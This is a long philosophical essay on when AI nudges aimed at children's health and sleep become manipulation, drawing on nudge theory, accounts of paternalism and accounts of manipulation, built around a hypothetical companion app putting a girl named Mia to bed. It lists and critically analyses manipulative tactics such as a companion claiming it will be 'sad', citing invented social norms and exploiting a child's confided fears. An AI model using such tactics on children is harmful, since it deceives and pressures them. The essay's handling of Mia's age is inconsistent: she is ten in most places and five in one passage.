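# AI nudging of children's health and behaviour: when encouragement becomes manipulation

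## What it means for an AI system to nudge a child

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do while leaving them free to do otherwise. Policymakers, employers and hospitals have used nudges on adults to raise pension saving or vaccination rates. Software now does something similar with children. A chatbot, companion app, talking toy or fitness tracker can prompt a child to sleep, eat a vegetable, go for a walk or calm down because a parent, doctor or company has judged that this would be good for the child. Much of this looks like ordinary care, but some of it looks more like manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion and that misuses the way a person decides, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

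### The school cafeteria

The word "nudge" in this sense comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose best-known example involves children. *The Cafeteria*, which opens their book *Nudge* (2008), describes a fictional woman called Carolyn who runs food services for a large city's schools. She keeps the menus the same and changes only where the food is placed. Some schools put desserts at the front of the line and others at the back; some put carrot sticks at eye level, others French fries. By rearranging the food, she can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. That figure is also invented, so the story illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how well it works.

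Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a choice architect, someone responsible for organising the context in which other people decide. This context, called choice architecture, includes the order of the dishes, a box already ticked on a form or the wording of two options. Carolyn cannot avoid this role, because the food has to go somewhere and every arrangement favours some foods over others. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of this context that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way without forbidding any options" and without much changing what the options cost or pay. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

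The category has since grown well beyond shelves and trays. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin reports that Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings, default rules, information about what people like you do, and even subliminal messages in favour of healthy food. The list is so broad that calling something a nudge cannot settle whether it is acceptable. In *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, Shang, Xiong and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on nudges in healthcare, and 22 of them raised concerns about autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices. The papers were generally less critical of nudges that make people stop and think than of covert defaults.

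Carolyn's carrots are also a case of paternalism, or close to one. On Dworkin's definition, one party acts paternalistically when it interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes the person will be better off. Thaler and Sunstein use a milder version, on which a policy is paternalistic if it tries to steer people toward what would make them better off "as judged by themselves". That test is useful for adults, since an employee whose company enrols them in a pension plan by default probably did want to save and never got round to the form. It is less useful for a child, who may sincerely judge near bedtime that another episode is better than sleep.

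An app has no beliefs about anyone's welfare in the ordinary sense, but Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that it can still fill the paternalist's role if it works toward a fixed target for the user's health and chooses its own means of reaching it. A reviewer of that paper objected that the real paternalist would be whoever makes people use the app, such as a health insurer. Kühler replies by analogy that parents who tell an older child to watch a younger one remain responsible, but the older child is now interfering too. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison.

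 An older sister takes her instructions from the parents, whereas the company behind an app can rewrite its behaviour overnight without asking them.

### Chatbots, companions, toys and health apps

Children meet several kinds of system that can steer them in this way. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on any subject, usually after the child has started the conversation. AI companions, such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, keep up an ongoing, relationship-like exchange with the user. *The Rise of AI Companions*, an issue brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, treats companions as a subset of chatbots distinguished by enhanced memory, emotional affirmation and conversational intimacy. It says developers build in these features to encourage repeated use and emotional disclosure. Talking toys, such as FoloToy's Kumma, contain a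 chatbot, and social robots add a body that can move and gesture.

Health apps, as Kühler describes them, track things like steps, weight and heart rate, then try to change behaviour through positive feedback, game-like rewards and sharing results with others, which adds social pressure. An AI health app also compares a user's data with general information about health, computes which behaviour would help that user most, and chooses how to motivate the user based on what has worked before.

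The labels matter less than they seem to, because a child can turn a homework tool into a companion by confiding in it. SickKids classifies ChatGPT as a task-oriented system, but one young respondent to a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend."

### How many children use them

That survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. A second survey from the same organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), gives a lower number for the younger group, with use rising from 36% at age nine to 55% at eleven and 73% by thirteen. It asked about AI in children's free time, which may explain part of the gap. In both surveys,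 many children use these products before the age of 13, the official minimum for the most popular chatbots.

Figures from outside the United States are similar. In Britain, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI. It also reports that 56% of ten-year-olds own a smartphone, rising to 83% at age 11. The Irish charity CyberSafeKids found that 26% of 8-to-12-year-olds used chatbots, up from 5% the year before, according to the Cork Independent's *More than 9,000 children surveyed in new report about AI use*. Toys and robots are harder to count; the examples Common Sense Media gave its March respondents included neither. About four in ten parents with a child of 12 or under say the child uses a voice assistant, according to The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for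 kids, AI chatbots*.

Published estimates of how many children treat AI as company vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers conducted in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Ofcom found that 11% used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Yet NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions* reports that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion.

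Wording probably explains much of the difference between these figures. The survey behind the 72% figure, as Robb presented it, listed chatting about your day and talking through feelings as examples of using a companion, and excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. JED's category is also wide. A student who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin a grade average could fall into it without thinking of ChatGPT as a friend. The lower figures are a better guide to how many children have something like a friendship with a machine, and the higher ones to how many might hear its advice at a bad moment.

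Many children already ask AI for health advice. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 57% of AI users had asked for information or advice about their health or body, including 42% of users aged 9 to 12. Of all the children surveyed, 73% would still go to a trusted adult first for this and 12% to a chatbot, but 27% of daily AI users would go to a chatbot first.

### Mia's bedtime

Mia is ten. Her father has installed a companion app on her tablet, and the app's task each evening is to get her into bed by nine.

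The app could encourage Mia to go to bed in many ways. At a quarter to nine it could switch to a quiet mode unless she taps to stay in the game, which makes bedtime the default. It could hold its reminder until the end of an episode, when stopping is easier. It could praise her for four early nights in a row, or tell her that most children her age are already asleep. A health app can do all of this, but a companion can also say that it will be sad if she stays up. It can also use what she has told it. If Mia confided on Monday that she was afraid of being tired in front of her class, the app could bring this up at ten to nine on Thursday. A talking toy or a robot could do the same in her bed, and her father would have no screen to take away.

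A companion could plausibly tell Mia that it was sleepy too. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers tried companion products, the companions often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep.

Under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, locking the tablet at nine is not a nudge, because the app has removed an option. Paying Mia for early nights is not a nudge either, because it changes her economic incentives. The sad companion is harder to classify. Mia can still stay up without losing any money, so the companion's sadness appears to be a nudge, just as the carrots are. But a nudge must also be easy to avoid. An adult can easily swipe away a notification, while a ten-year-old who believes that a friend will be hurt may find it much harder.

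The app might also learn which of these methods works on Mia and use that one, which would make it a personalised nudge. As *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) points out, a system that learns from its users' behaviour can produce nudges that its designers never planned. Whether any of this would improve Mia's sleep is a separate question that would need testing.

The app serves the interests of Mia, her father and the company that makes it. Mia needs sleep, as all children do. Her father's wishes may not quite match her interests: perhaps he chose nine o'clock because she is exhausted at school, or perhaps he would like an hour to himself. The company needs revenue. Carolyn's friends suggested that she might simply maximise profits, but Thaler and Sunstein doubted that she should if it made the children less healthy, especially as she works for the school district,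 whereas the maker of Mia's app has no such employer.

The company that makes Mia's app has a reason to get her to sleep if that is why her father pays a monthly subscription, but it has a reason to keep her up if its revenue depends on how long she keeps talking. The audit framework describes this conflict on social media, where systems that hold young people's attention can lead them to put off sleep. What a child tells an app can also be worth money. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 24% of teenage users of AI companions had shared personal or private information, under terms of service that often give companies perpetual rights to it.

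One feature can serve all of these purposes. Suppose the companion tells Mia a story every night, but only once she is in bed. She goes up at nine without a fuss, and her father gets his quiet hour. After a few months she finds it hard to fall asleep without the product, which benefits the company. By Dworkin's definition, the company may not be acting paternalistically, because it isn't telling the story only for Mia's sake. Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" is too strict, a question most real products would raise.

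Mia's father can see that she is in bed on time, but not whether the app has served her interests, his wishes or the company's interest in keeping his subscription. It may well have served all three. Which ways of getting Mia to bed by nine are acceptable, and who may use them?

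## When paternalism toward children is justified

Hardly anyone objects when a father sends his ten-year-old to bed at nine, but most people would think it outrageous if he did the same to his wife or a lodger. Parents give children orders, expect obedience and sometimes use force. Noggle observes in *Special Agents* (2002) that the same relationship between adults would count as oppression. If children are persons too, something has to explain the difference, and that explanation should also help to settle what an app may do on behalf of Mia's father.

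### The argument from missing capacities

The usual explanation appeals to capacities, the abilities people need in order to look after their own interests. It runs roughly like this:

1. Children lack some of the capacities they need to judge and pursue their own good.
2. Adults have those capacities and can use them on a child's behalf.
3. So adults may usually override a child's choice when this leaves the child better off.

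Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, finds this argument much harder to defend than its popularity suggests. Godwin considers force and coercion and excludes nudges, so not all of the analysis applies here. A reminder at a quarter to nine interferes with Mia far less than a parent carrying her upstairs. But the point about capacity applies to both. Her father has a reason to prompt her for her own good only if she would do worse without the prompt.

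Godwin separates the capacity to reach a sensible decision from the capacity to carry it out. For example, three people in a town might have sugary diets that will give them type 2 diabetes. The first refuses to believe that sugar plays any part. The second accepts the evidence and resolves to cut down, but keeps buying sweets. The third accepts the evidence and stops buying them. A town official could order all three to agree to a new diet, or forbid the shops to sell them sugar. The order is pointless for the second person, who has already resolved to cut down, though the shop ban might help. For the third, both measures are humiliating and bring no benefit.

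Mia could be in any of these positions. If she thinks sleep is unimportant, someone should tell her why it matters. If she means to go to bed but loses track of time in a game, a reminder would help. If she already goes to bed on her own most nights, the app's reminders are only a nuisance. She may also manage bedtime well but breakfast badly, because the two require different abilities.

Defenders of the capacity argument often reply that children's incapacity is more general than this, since children cannot appreciate their future interests. Godwin cites an experiment in which the psychologists Atance and Meltzoff described imaginary future situations to young children and asked what they would need to take with them. Among three-year-olds, 74% chose correctly, rising to 91% at four and 97% at five, and nearly all the four- and five-year-olds explained their choice by what they expected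 to need. Choosing a useful object is much easier than leaving a game for the sake of the next morning, but the result rules out the claim that five-year-olds cannot think about the future at all.

Children also know less than adults, but their choices usually require less knowledge. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism Towards Children*, points out that a child in nursery chooses what to play and with whom, while an adult at work may have to choose an investment or a diagnosis. Grill concludes that from about age seven, most children's wills work much like adults' wills, though children are often short-sighted about what will matter to them next year, or even in the next few minutes.

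A more awkward problem is that adults have the same failings. In one of Godwin's cases, a 12-year-old and a 42-year-old arrive at a hospital with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the odds and would rather rely on antibiotics than lose the foot. The doctor thinks both are choosing badly but feels bound to respect only the adult's choice. The adult's judgement was no better than the child's, so it cannot justify the difference. Capacities explain why paternalism is useful more often with children, but not why an adult with the same incapacity should be exempt.

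One could answer that age is a good enough proxy, since nobody can examine every person before every decision. Godwin replies that governments test drivers individually, and that people who deal with someone often know far more about them than their age. This seems right about bedtime, since Mia's father has known her for ten years, and even a month of recorded bedtimes would show whether she needs prompting. The reply is less convincing for a law or product setting that has to cover millions of strangers.

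The claim that adults can make up for what children lack holds only if the adults know what is good for the particular child and are actually pursuing it. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, adds that a child's incapacity is the same whichever adult is involved, so it cannot by itself explain why a parent may do what a stranger may not. For Schroeder, paternalism is wrong when someone who is not your parent acts as if they were. Grandparents, teachers and coaches also have some licence, which can grow with the relationship. Godwin thinks special parental duties settle at most who should act paternalistically, not when. But both questions need an answer, and a company that ships an app with an eight o'clock bedtime for every ten-year-old has answered neither. The company does not know what is good for Mia, and any authority the setting has comes from her father, who leaves it switched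 on.

### What it costs a child to be overruled

Even if the judgement about Mia's sleep is correct, overruling her is justified only if the benefit outweighs the harm of overruling her. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any such harm.

Tamar Schapiro, a Kantian philosopher, thinks that a child does not yet have a settled will of her own, so that "by interfering with a child's action, we do not thereby violate her". Godwin objects that any standard strict enough to exclude children also excludes most adults. In a twenty-year study of moral development by Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, fewer than one in ten participants got beyond conventional rules to judgements based on rights and principles, and none reached the highest stage, which is closest to Kant's ideal.

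Fives (2018), in *Paternalism and moral conflict*, takes the opposite view from Schapiro, arguing that parents commit a prima facie wrong when they interfere with a child's liberty for the child's own good. This means that something counts against the act even when its benefits justify it overall. Fives applies this to competent and incompetent children alike. The view fits how considerate parents behave, though it may sound excessive when applied to bedtime. They give reasons, offer a choice where they can and apologise if they were mistaken. If nothing counted against overruling a child, Mia's father would have no reason to prefer a reminder to a locked tablet when both would work.

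Grill's position lies between these two. Paternalism toward children needs the same kind of justification as paternalism toward adults, but the justification is easier to find because children gain more from interference and lose less by it. They have fewer long-term plans to upset, and they are used to other people controlling them. The last point deserves some suspicion, since people can get used to bad treatment. Grill also warns that many children stay oppressed partly because people think they have no proper will. Godwin notes that having your will overridden can be humiliating no matter how well you reason.

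Fives seems right that paternalism toward children has a downside, though its size depends heavily on the method. It is very small for one bedtime reminder, but would be much larger for forty prompts a day about water, posture, steps and vegetables, even if each prompt were harmless.

### Making up for a lack and taking advantage of it

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong's account of paternalism fits nudges better than accounts based on force. Quong, as quoted by Schroeder, holds that paternalism involves a "negative judgement about the ability of others to run their own lives". On this account, even a welcome offer can be paternalistic. Schroeder's example is a parent who promises dessert to children who finish their vegetables. The children are delighted, but the parent makes the offer because they would otherwise leave the vegetables. The reminders on Mia's tablet are paternalistic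 for the same reason. An adult could reasonably take offence at such a judgement, but it is often true of a young child.

In 2017, the political philosopher Brian Carey built on Quong's account to distinguish two kinds of paternalism. Compensatory paternalism makes up for a capacity that the child lacks, and Carey thinks it is usually permissible. Non-compensatory paternalism also aims at the child's good but does not make up for a missing capacity. Carey thinks this kind is much harder to justify and is sometimes wrong even toward children.

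In one of Carey's examples, children benefit from being deceived into believing in Santa Claus, but it is implausible that they would be harmed without the deception. In a more serious example, a boy called Charlie grows up unprepared for adulthood because of how his parents raised him. Carey asks us to assume that they could foresee this and could have prepared him without much burden to themselves.

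Such treatment needs a better defence than a reminder does. If Mia loses track of time, her father has a reason to remind her, and the reminder makes up for her lapse. Charlie's parents cannot defend themselves this way. His immaturity allowed them to raise him as they did, but their methods did not make up for it, and he reached adulthood less capable than he could have been. The usual excuse for paternalism toward children is that they cannot yet manage by themselves, which does not justify treatment that keeps them from becoming able to.

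The distinction doesn't rule out every case. Many parents would say that the pleasure of Christmas morning justifies the lie about Santa Claus. Millum (2024), in *Lying To Our Children*, finds even this lie hard to justify, because it breaches a child's trust and parents have other ways to make a child happy.

A reminder that helps Mia notice the time is compensatory. The companion's nightly story looks more like Charlie's upbringing if it leaves her unable to fall asleep without the product. A compensatory prompt should also become unnecessary. Once Mia can watch the clock herself, her father no longer has a reason to keep the reminder. An app should likewise reduce its prompts as a child improves, but a company that earns money from continued use has little incentive to build an app that does this.

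Suppose Mia's father has guests on Saturday, so he moves her bedtime to half past seven, and the app tells her as usual that her body needs rest. This isn't paternalism, because he isn't doing it for her good. Drerup (2017), in *What Exactly (if Anything) Is Wrong with Paternalism Towards Children?*, gives the similar example of a government that defends a helmet law for cyclists by citing the cost of accidents to insurance companies.

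A parent may reasonably want a quiet evening, and a child who shares a house sometimes has to give way. But the capacity argument does not support him here. He has to defend the early bedtime as fair to both of them, and he could begin by telling Mia that guests are coming. The message about her body misleads her about the reason for the early bedtime. Millum argues that benefits to the deceiver should usually not count in favour of the deception: nobody may lie about a bus timetable to get a seat to themselves, and a parent's duty of care if anything sets a stricter standard. Millum thinks it may be acceptable to tell a young child that the park is closing when the alternative is a late dinner and a miserable child, but in that case the child benefits too.

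Most bedtimes suit both parent and child, which is fine. A rough check on the father's motives is whether he would keep Mia's nine o'clock bedtime on an evening when he was going out and someone else was putting her to bed.

### The adult the child will become

Many people would defend Mia's bedtime by pointing to her future. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so adults must not close off choices the child will be entitled to make once grown. This supports some paternalism, since a girl who is too exhausted to learn at school may have fewer options at eighteen. It also limits paternalism, because Charlie's parents wronged the adult he would become, no matter how happy they made him as a boy.

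Grill doubts that the beginning of adulthood deserves such special treatment. If the aim is the greatest ability to choose among the widest range of options, people may come closer to it at thirty. A happy childhood also matters for its own sake. *Why Well-Being as an Educational Aim Constrains Paternalism in Schools* (Krepski, 2025) draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus's list of goods fully available only to children, including imaginary play and discovering the world. An app that counts a child's steps on every walk might improve her fitness at forty but spoil the play and discovery she would otherwise enjoy on those walks.

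A child's future gratitude is also a less reliable justification than it looks. Grill reports the philosopher David Archard's warning that an interference may itself produce the adult who approves of it. Someone who grew up with a fitness app may thank her parents for it because using it led her to care about what it measured. With a different childhood, she might have been equally grateful for something else. Partly for this reason, some philosophers judge a person's autonomy by how she came to hold her values.

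Matthew Clayton thinks parents can wrong a child even if they leave every future option open. Hohl (2025) sets out and replies to this view in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*. Clayton argues that parents should stay neutral on questions about how to live, such as religion, because a child cannot yet consent to having someone else choose her ends. He considers the parents' motive crucial. If one family serves meat to give their children a balanced diet, and another serves the same meat to turn theirs into committed meat-eaters, only the second family does something wrong.

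Hohl thinks this is too strict and distinguishes trying to convince a child from trying to set the child's ends. Parents may argue for their values if they encourage reflection, argue truthfully, show respect for other views, and do not use the child as an instrument or threaten sanctions. They must also make sure the child meets significant influences they do not control.

Hohl's distinction is more persuasive, since it is hard to see how parents could live by their convictions without ever recommending them. Its conditions are also hard for a companion app to meet. Suppose Mia's parents are vegetarians on principle and set the companion to praise meals without meat. It doesn't give her reasons or encourage her to reflect. It may also seem to Mia like an independent friend who agrees with her parents, when they chose what it would say. Her parents then control an influence that she needs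 to be independent of them.

### Whether health is a neutral good

Clayton's and Hohl's limits both concern values on which reasonable people disagree. If health is not one of those values, the limits do not apply to it, and anyone with good intentions could promote it. This argument has some force, because sleep, food and freedom from pain are useful in almost any life Mia might choose, and Clayton's own example accepts a balanced diet as a suitable motive.

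Schools often rely on a list of things that are supposed to be good for every child. Krepski argues that the way these things are chosen, defined and weighted tends to be arbitrary and elitist. Adults write the lists for children, who may draw their well-being from quite different mixtures of things. Krepski also holds that autonomy is necessary for a pupil's well-being, so a school that ignores what pupils want cannot fully serve their good. The recommended alternative is soft paternalism, which Drerup defines as intervening only when a person is probably not competent or autonomous enough to decide.

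Krepski is writing about classrooms, and the claim that autonomy is necessary may be too strong even there. A six-year-old who chooses almost nothing can still have a very good week. But if choosing for yourself is even one part of a good life, a health app's prompt that replaces a child's choice has to bring enough benefit to make up for the loss. Krepski's questions about weighting also seem more damaging than the ones about what goes on the list. Reasonable families agree that tooth decay is bad for children, but they disagree about how much pleasure, custom or time together a small improvement in health is worth.

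Making a child eat vegetables before dessert is a standard example of justified paternalism, because the health benefit is large and the loss of liberty is trivial. But food also plays a part in religion, hospitality and affection. If an app tells a boy to refuse a second helping at his grandmother's table, its designers have made a judgement about how much those things matter, even if they didn't realise it.

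Paternalism about body weight is even harder to justify. Godwin observes that most adults who diet to lose weight eventually regain it, which suggests that they lack the capacity to carry out a decision they have sincerely made. A prompt that tells a nine-year-old to lose weight relies on that same capacity, and the child also doesn't do the shopping. If compensatory paternalism about weight is possible, it will usually consist of a parent buying and cooking different food, perhaps without mentioning anyone's body. The prompt doesn't change the food at home, and it gives the child something to feel ashamed of.

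A target weight can also imply that a body ought to look a certain way. Drerup distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people use to reach their own ends, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves. If a girl wants to play a whole football match without getting out of breath, a suggestion about training helps her do what she already wants. Persuading her that she ought to want to be thinner changes what she wants, and a company should not do that to other people's children.

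Some decisions about a child's health depend on contested views of how to live. A teacher, an aunt or an app can encourage a child to brush her teeth or get enough sleep without taking sides. But setting a goal for her weight, or deciding which foods are virtuous, calls for someone who knows the child and her family and will answer for the result. That usually means her parents, with a doctor's advice if there is a medical problem.

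### Five, ten and sixteen

If a child's capacity varies from one decision to the next, no single age can mark when she is ready to make all of them. Schapiro allows for this with "domains of discretion", areas of life in which a child gradually comes to make her own choices. In one of her examples, a father lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas as long as they suit the weather. Schroeder doubts that children ever master a domain completely, having watched two children choose pyjamas out of jealousy over the colour. Even so, parents can apply the idea by handing over decisions one at a time and expecting some to go badly.

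Millum thinks that in many areas of life young children lack stable values and cannot yet decide on the basis of reasons, so paternalism does not wrongly replace their judgement with someone else's. Mia, who is five, can choose her pyjamas and her story, while her father sets her bedtime. She can imagine being tired tomorrow, but that is unlikely to make her stop a game tonight. The case for overruling her about sleep is about as strong as it will ever be. However, she trusts her father, and Millum regards breaches of that trust as serious at any age.

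According to Grill, the philosopher Amy Mullin finds some autonomy even in children under ten, who can keep to a goal, understand how their actions affect it and believe that they can reach it. Although Feinberg was concerned with the future adult, he thought that children acquire many or most of an adult's liberties at "ten or twelve". Millum says that we should not manipulate a ten-year-old into going out to play with friends, even if we know that the child would be happier outside, though deception may be permissible when there is a risk of death or serious injury.

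Bedtime on a school night is much less serious. Mia's father can still insist on nine o'clock, because she needs the sleep and is not yet good at stopping. But he should explain why, and listen if she argues for half past nine on Fridays. The best argument for a reminder at this age is that it helps her with something she cares about herself, such as not being tired in front of her class.

It is less clear whether paternalism toward 16-year-olds is justified. Grill accepts that adolescents take more risks than adults and that strong feelings easily overwhelm them. Feinberg thought that even a 15-year-old could not make a fully voluntary investment in real estate, because they would not fully understand what it would mean over a lifetime. Grill replies that no adult could meet that standard either. Schapiro describes adolescents as still in search of themselves, but Schroeder points out that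 the same is true of many people in their twenties, who nonetheless choose their own bedtimes. Hohl does not count teenagers as children when it comes to judging values.

By sixteen, the presumption should therefore have shifted against paternalism in ordinary decisions about sleep, food and exercise. Adults can still inform and advise, and they should step in if a teenager is starving herself or in comparable danger. Otherwise, to override a teenager's decision, they need evidence beyond her age that she cannot manage that particular decision. Mia may still be bad at going to bed at sixteen, but her father may be too, and an app can properly offer her the same kind of reminder it could offer him, one that the user sets and can turn off.

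## What makes an influence manipulative

Mia's father may be right to want her in bed by nine and still use the wrong means to get her there. Suppose she is ten, and the companion app on her tablet could try any of these:

- a reminder of her own goal: "You wanted to be wide awake for school tomorrow, and it's nearly nine"
- a screen that dims at nine by default, which she can reverse with one tap
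- a true statement that most children her age are asleep by now
- the same statement, invented by the company
- "I'll be sad if you stay up"
- a warning that she is about to lose her twelve-night streak of early bedtimes
- a reminder that repeats every two minutes until she puts the tablet down

The everyday word "manipulation" covers a wide range of tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten that one person might try on another once honest argument has failed. They include charm, exaggeration, guilt-tripping, nagging and threatening to sulk. Most people would call some of these manipulative, though they would probably disagree about which. All of them could reasonably be called manipulation, yet charm and nagging have little obviously in common.

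### Five accounts and their counterexamples

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, which are the abilities to check beliefs for consistency, weigh options against one's values, change one's mind in light of new information, and act on the result. An influence bypasses these capacities if it produces behaviour without involving them, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. It subverts them if the person still reasons but the influence makes the reasoning go wrong, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law.

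Gorin thinks this view is false. Imagine that someone plans to tell you a lie in two months' time. To earn your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for everything you came to believe. But if you later read his diary, you would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. A companion app could do the same to Mia by giving her honest advice about sleep for a year so that she would trust its advice about what to ask for on her birthday, and no single bedtime message would look wrong.

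Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write on the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially influential, a manipulator affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why people who later discover the influence feel that someone has played them like a puppet.

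The best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants and how they are trying to get it. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that such open influence is not manipulation. On their view, if you know that someone is making you feel guilty and you cannot resist, they have coerced you; if you could have resisted, you have simply acted on a bad reason. This seems too neat when the companion tells Mia "I'll be sad if you stay up". Calling that coercion would be an exaggeration, but saying only that Mia acted on a bad reason ignores the companion's responsibility for giving her that reason.

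In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a broad form of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello falsely believe that his wife is unfaithful and feel jealous without cause.

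In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives a counterexample to the trickery account. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, she has no false belief and her alarm is appropriate. Klenk also thinks the account wrongly excludes school cafeteria managers like Carolyn, who have no wish to mislead the students. This case is less persuasive, because many people would deny that Carolyn manipulates anyone. Noggle has since widened the account. In the 2025 version, a manipulator gets the target to make a mistake, which can include giving in to pressure against their own better judgement.

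Another group of accounts explains manipulation in terms of pressure. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this as manipulation, their term for influence that falls between persuasion and coercion. But manipulation can also work without pressure, as when Iago drops a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicion. Most of these writers therefore claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

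Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness. This account applies well to children, because pressure that an adult would easily resist may be too much for a ten-year-old. But it does not explain what deception and pressure have in common.

Klenk's own answer is carelessness. Manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what they want. To avoid manipulating someone, you have to meet two conditions:

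1. Your method does reveal reasons to the other person.
2. You would have chosen a different method if it had not.

A politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment, but only because they win votes, meets the first condition and fails the second. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true.

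This account works for Mark, Iago and the nagging teenager, but it also seems to cover a father who sings a lullaby. He sings because it sends his daughter to sleep, and the song gives her no reason to sleep. Klenk would probably accept this, since he thinks parents may often manipulate young children and that manipulation is not always wrong. But then we could call an influence manipulative without knowing whether there is anything to object to.

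Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, prefers a broader definition, in which a manipulator fails to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) said that manipulation does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" this capacity. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum objected that how much is sufficient is itself a question about values. The new wording has the same problem, particularly with children, because we would have to know how much room for deliberation an app should give a ten-year-old before we could tell whether it had respected her capacity for it.

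Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case, and Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. For Cohen, an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Manipulation can still be studied without a sharp definition. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists study mountains and people climb them even though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain. For judging an app, the five accounts may be most useful as warning signs.

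### The seven messages

The table shows how each account applies to Mia's app, assuming that the companion has no feelings, its makers know this, and an early night would be good for her.

| Message | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of her own goal | No | No | No | No | Only if chosen just because it works |
| Screen dims at nine by default | Yes | Only if nobody explains it | No | No | Yes |
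| True statement about other children | Disputed | Probably not | Only if meant to make her feel odd | Slight | Only if chosen just because it works |
| Invented statement about other children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| "I'll be sad if you stay up" | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve-night streak about to be lost | Probably | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Reminder every two minutes | Only by wearing her down | No | Only on a wide reading | Yes | Yes |

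The accounts give the most similar verdicts on the reminder of Mia's own goal and the invented statement. Their verdicts on the others differ because each account is based on something different: what happens in Mia's mind, what she can see, or why someone chose the message.

The true and invented statements about other children have the same wording and would feel the same to Mia, so a pressure account gives no way to distinguish them. This is a serious weakness, since one of them is a lie. The true statement is harder to judge. If most ten-year-olds are asleep by nine, that is some evidence that nine is a sensible bedtime, and Mia could reasonably consider it. But she might go to bed only because she doesn't want to be the odd one out. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss a similar message, in which Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. They think that the message,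 though true, may have been manipulative if its purpose was hidden. A bedtime app's purpose is fairly obvious, so this concern applies less to it.

The accounts differ most on the dimming screen. It gives Mia no false belief, and she can undo it with one tap, so it doesn't trick her or put much pressure on her. But it relies on her not bothering to tap, and it doesn't tell her why she should stop. Her father could fix most of this by telling her on Sunday afternoon, "The screen will go dim at nine so that you notice the time." The setting would stay the same, but Mia could then treat the dimming as a signal and decide what to do about it.

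"I'll be sad if you stay up" looks manipulative on almost every account of manipulation. It asks Mia to consider a friend's feelings, which is a good way to reason, but the machine has no feelings to consider. If her grandmother said the same thing and meant it, she would still be pressuring Mia, but she wouldn't be tricking her. Whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to simulate feelings is a separate question.

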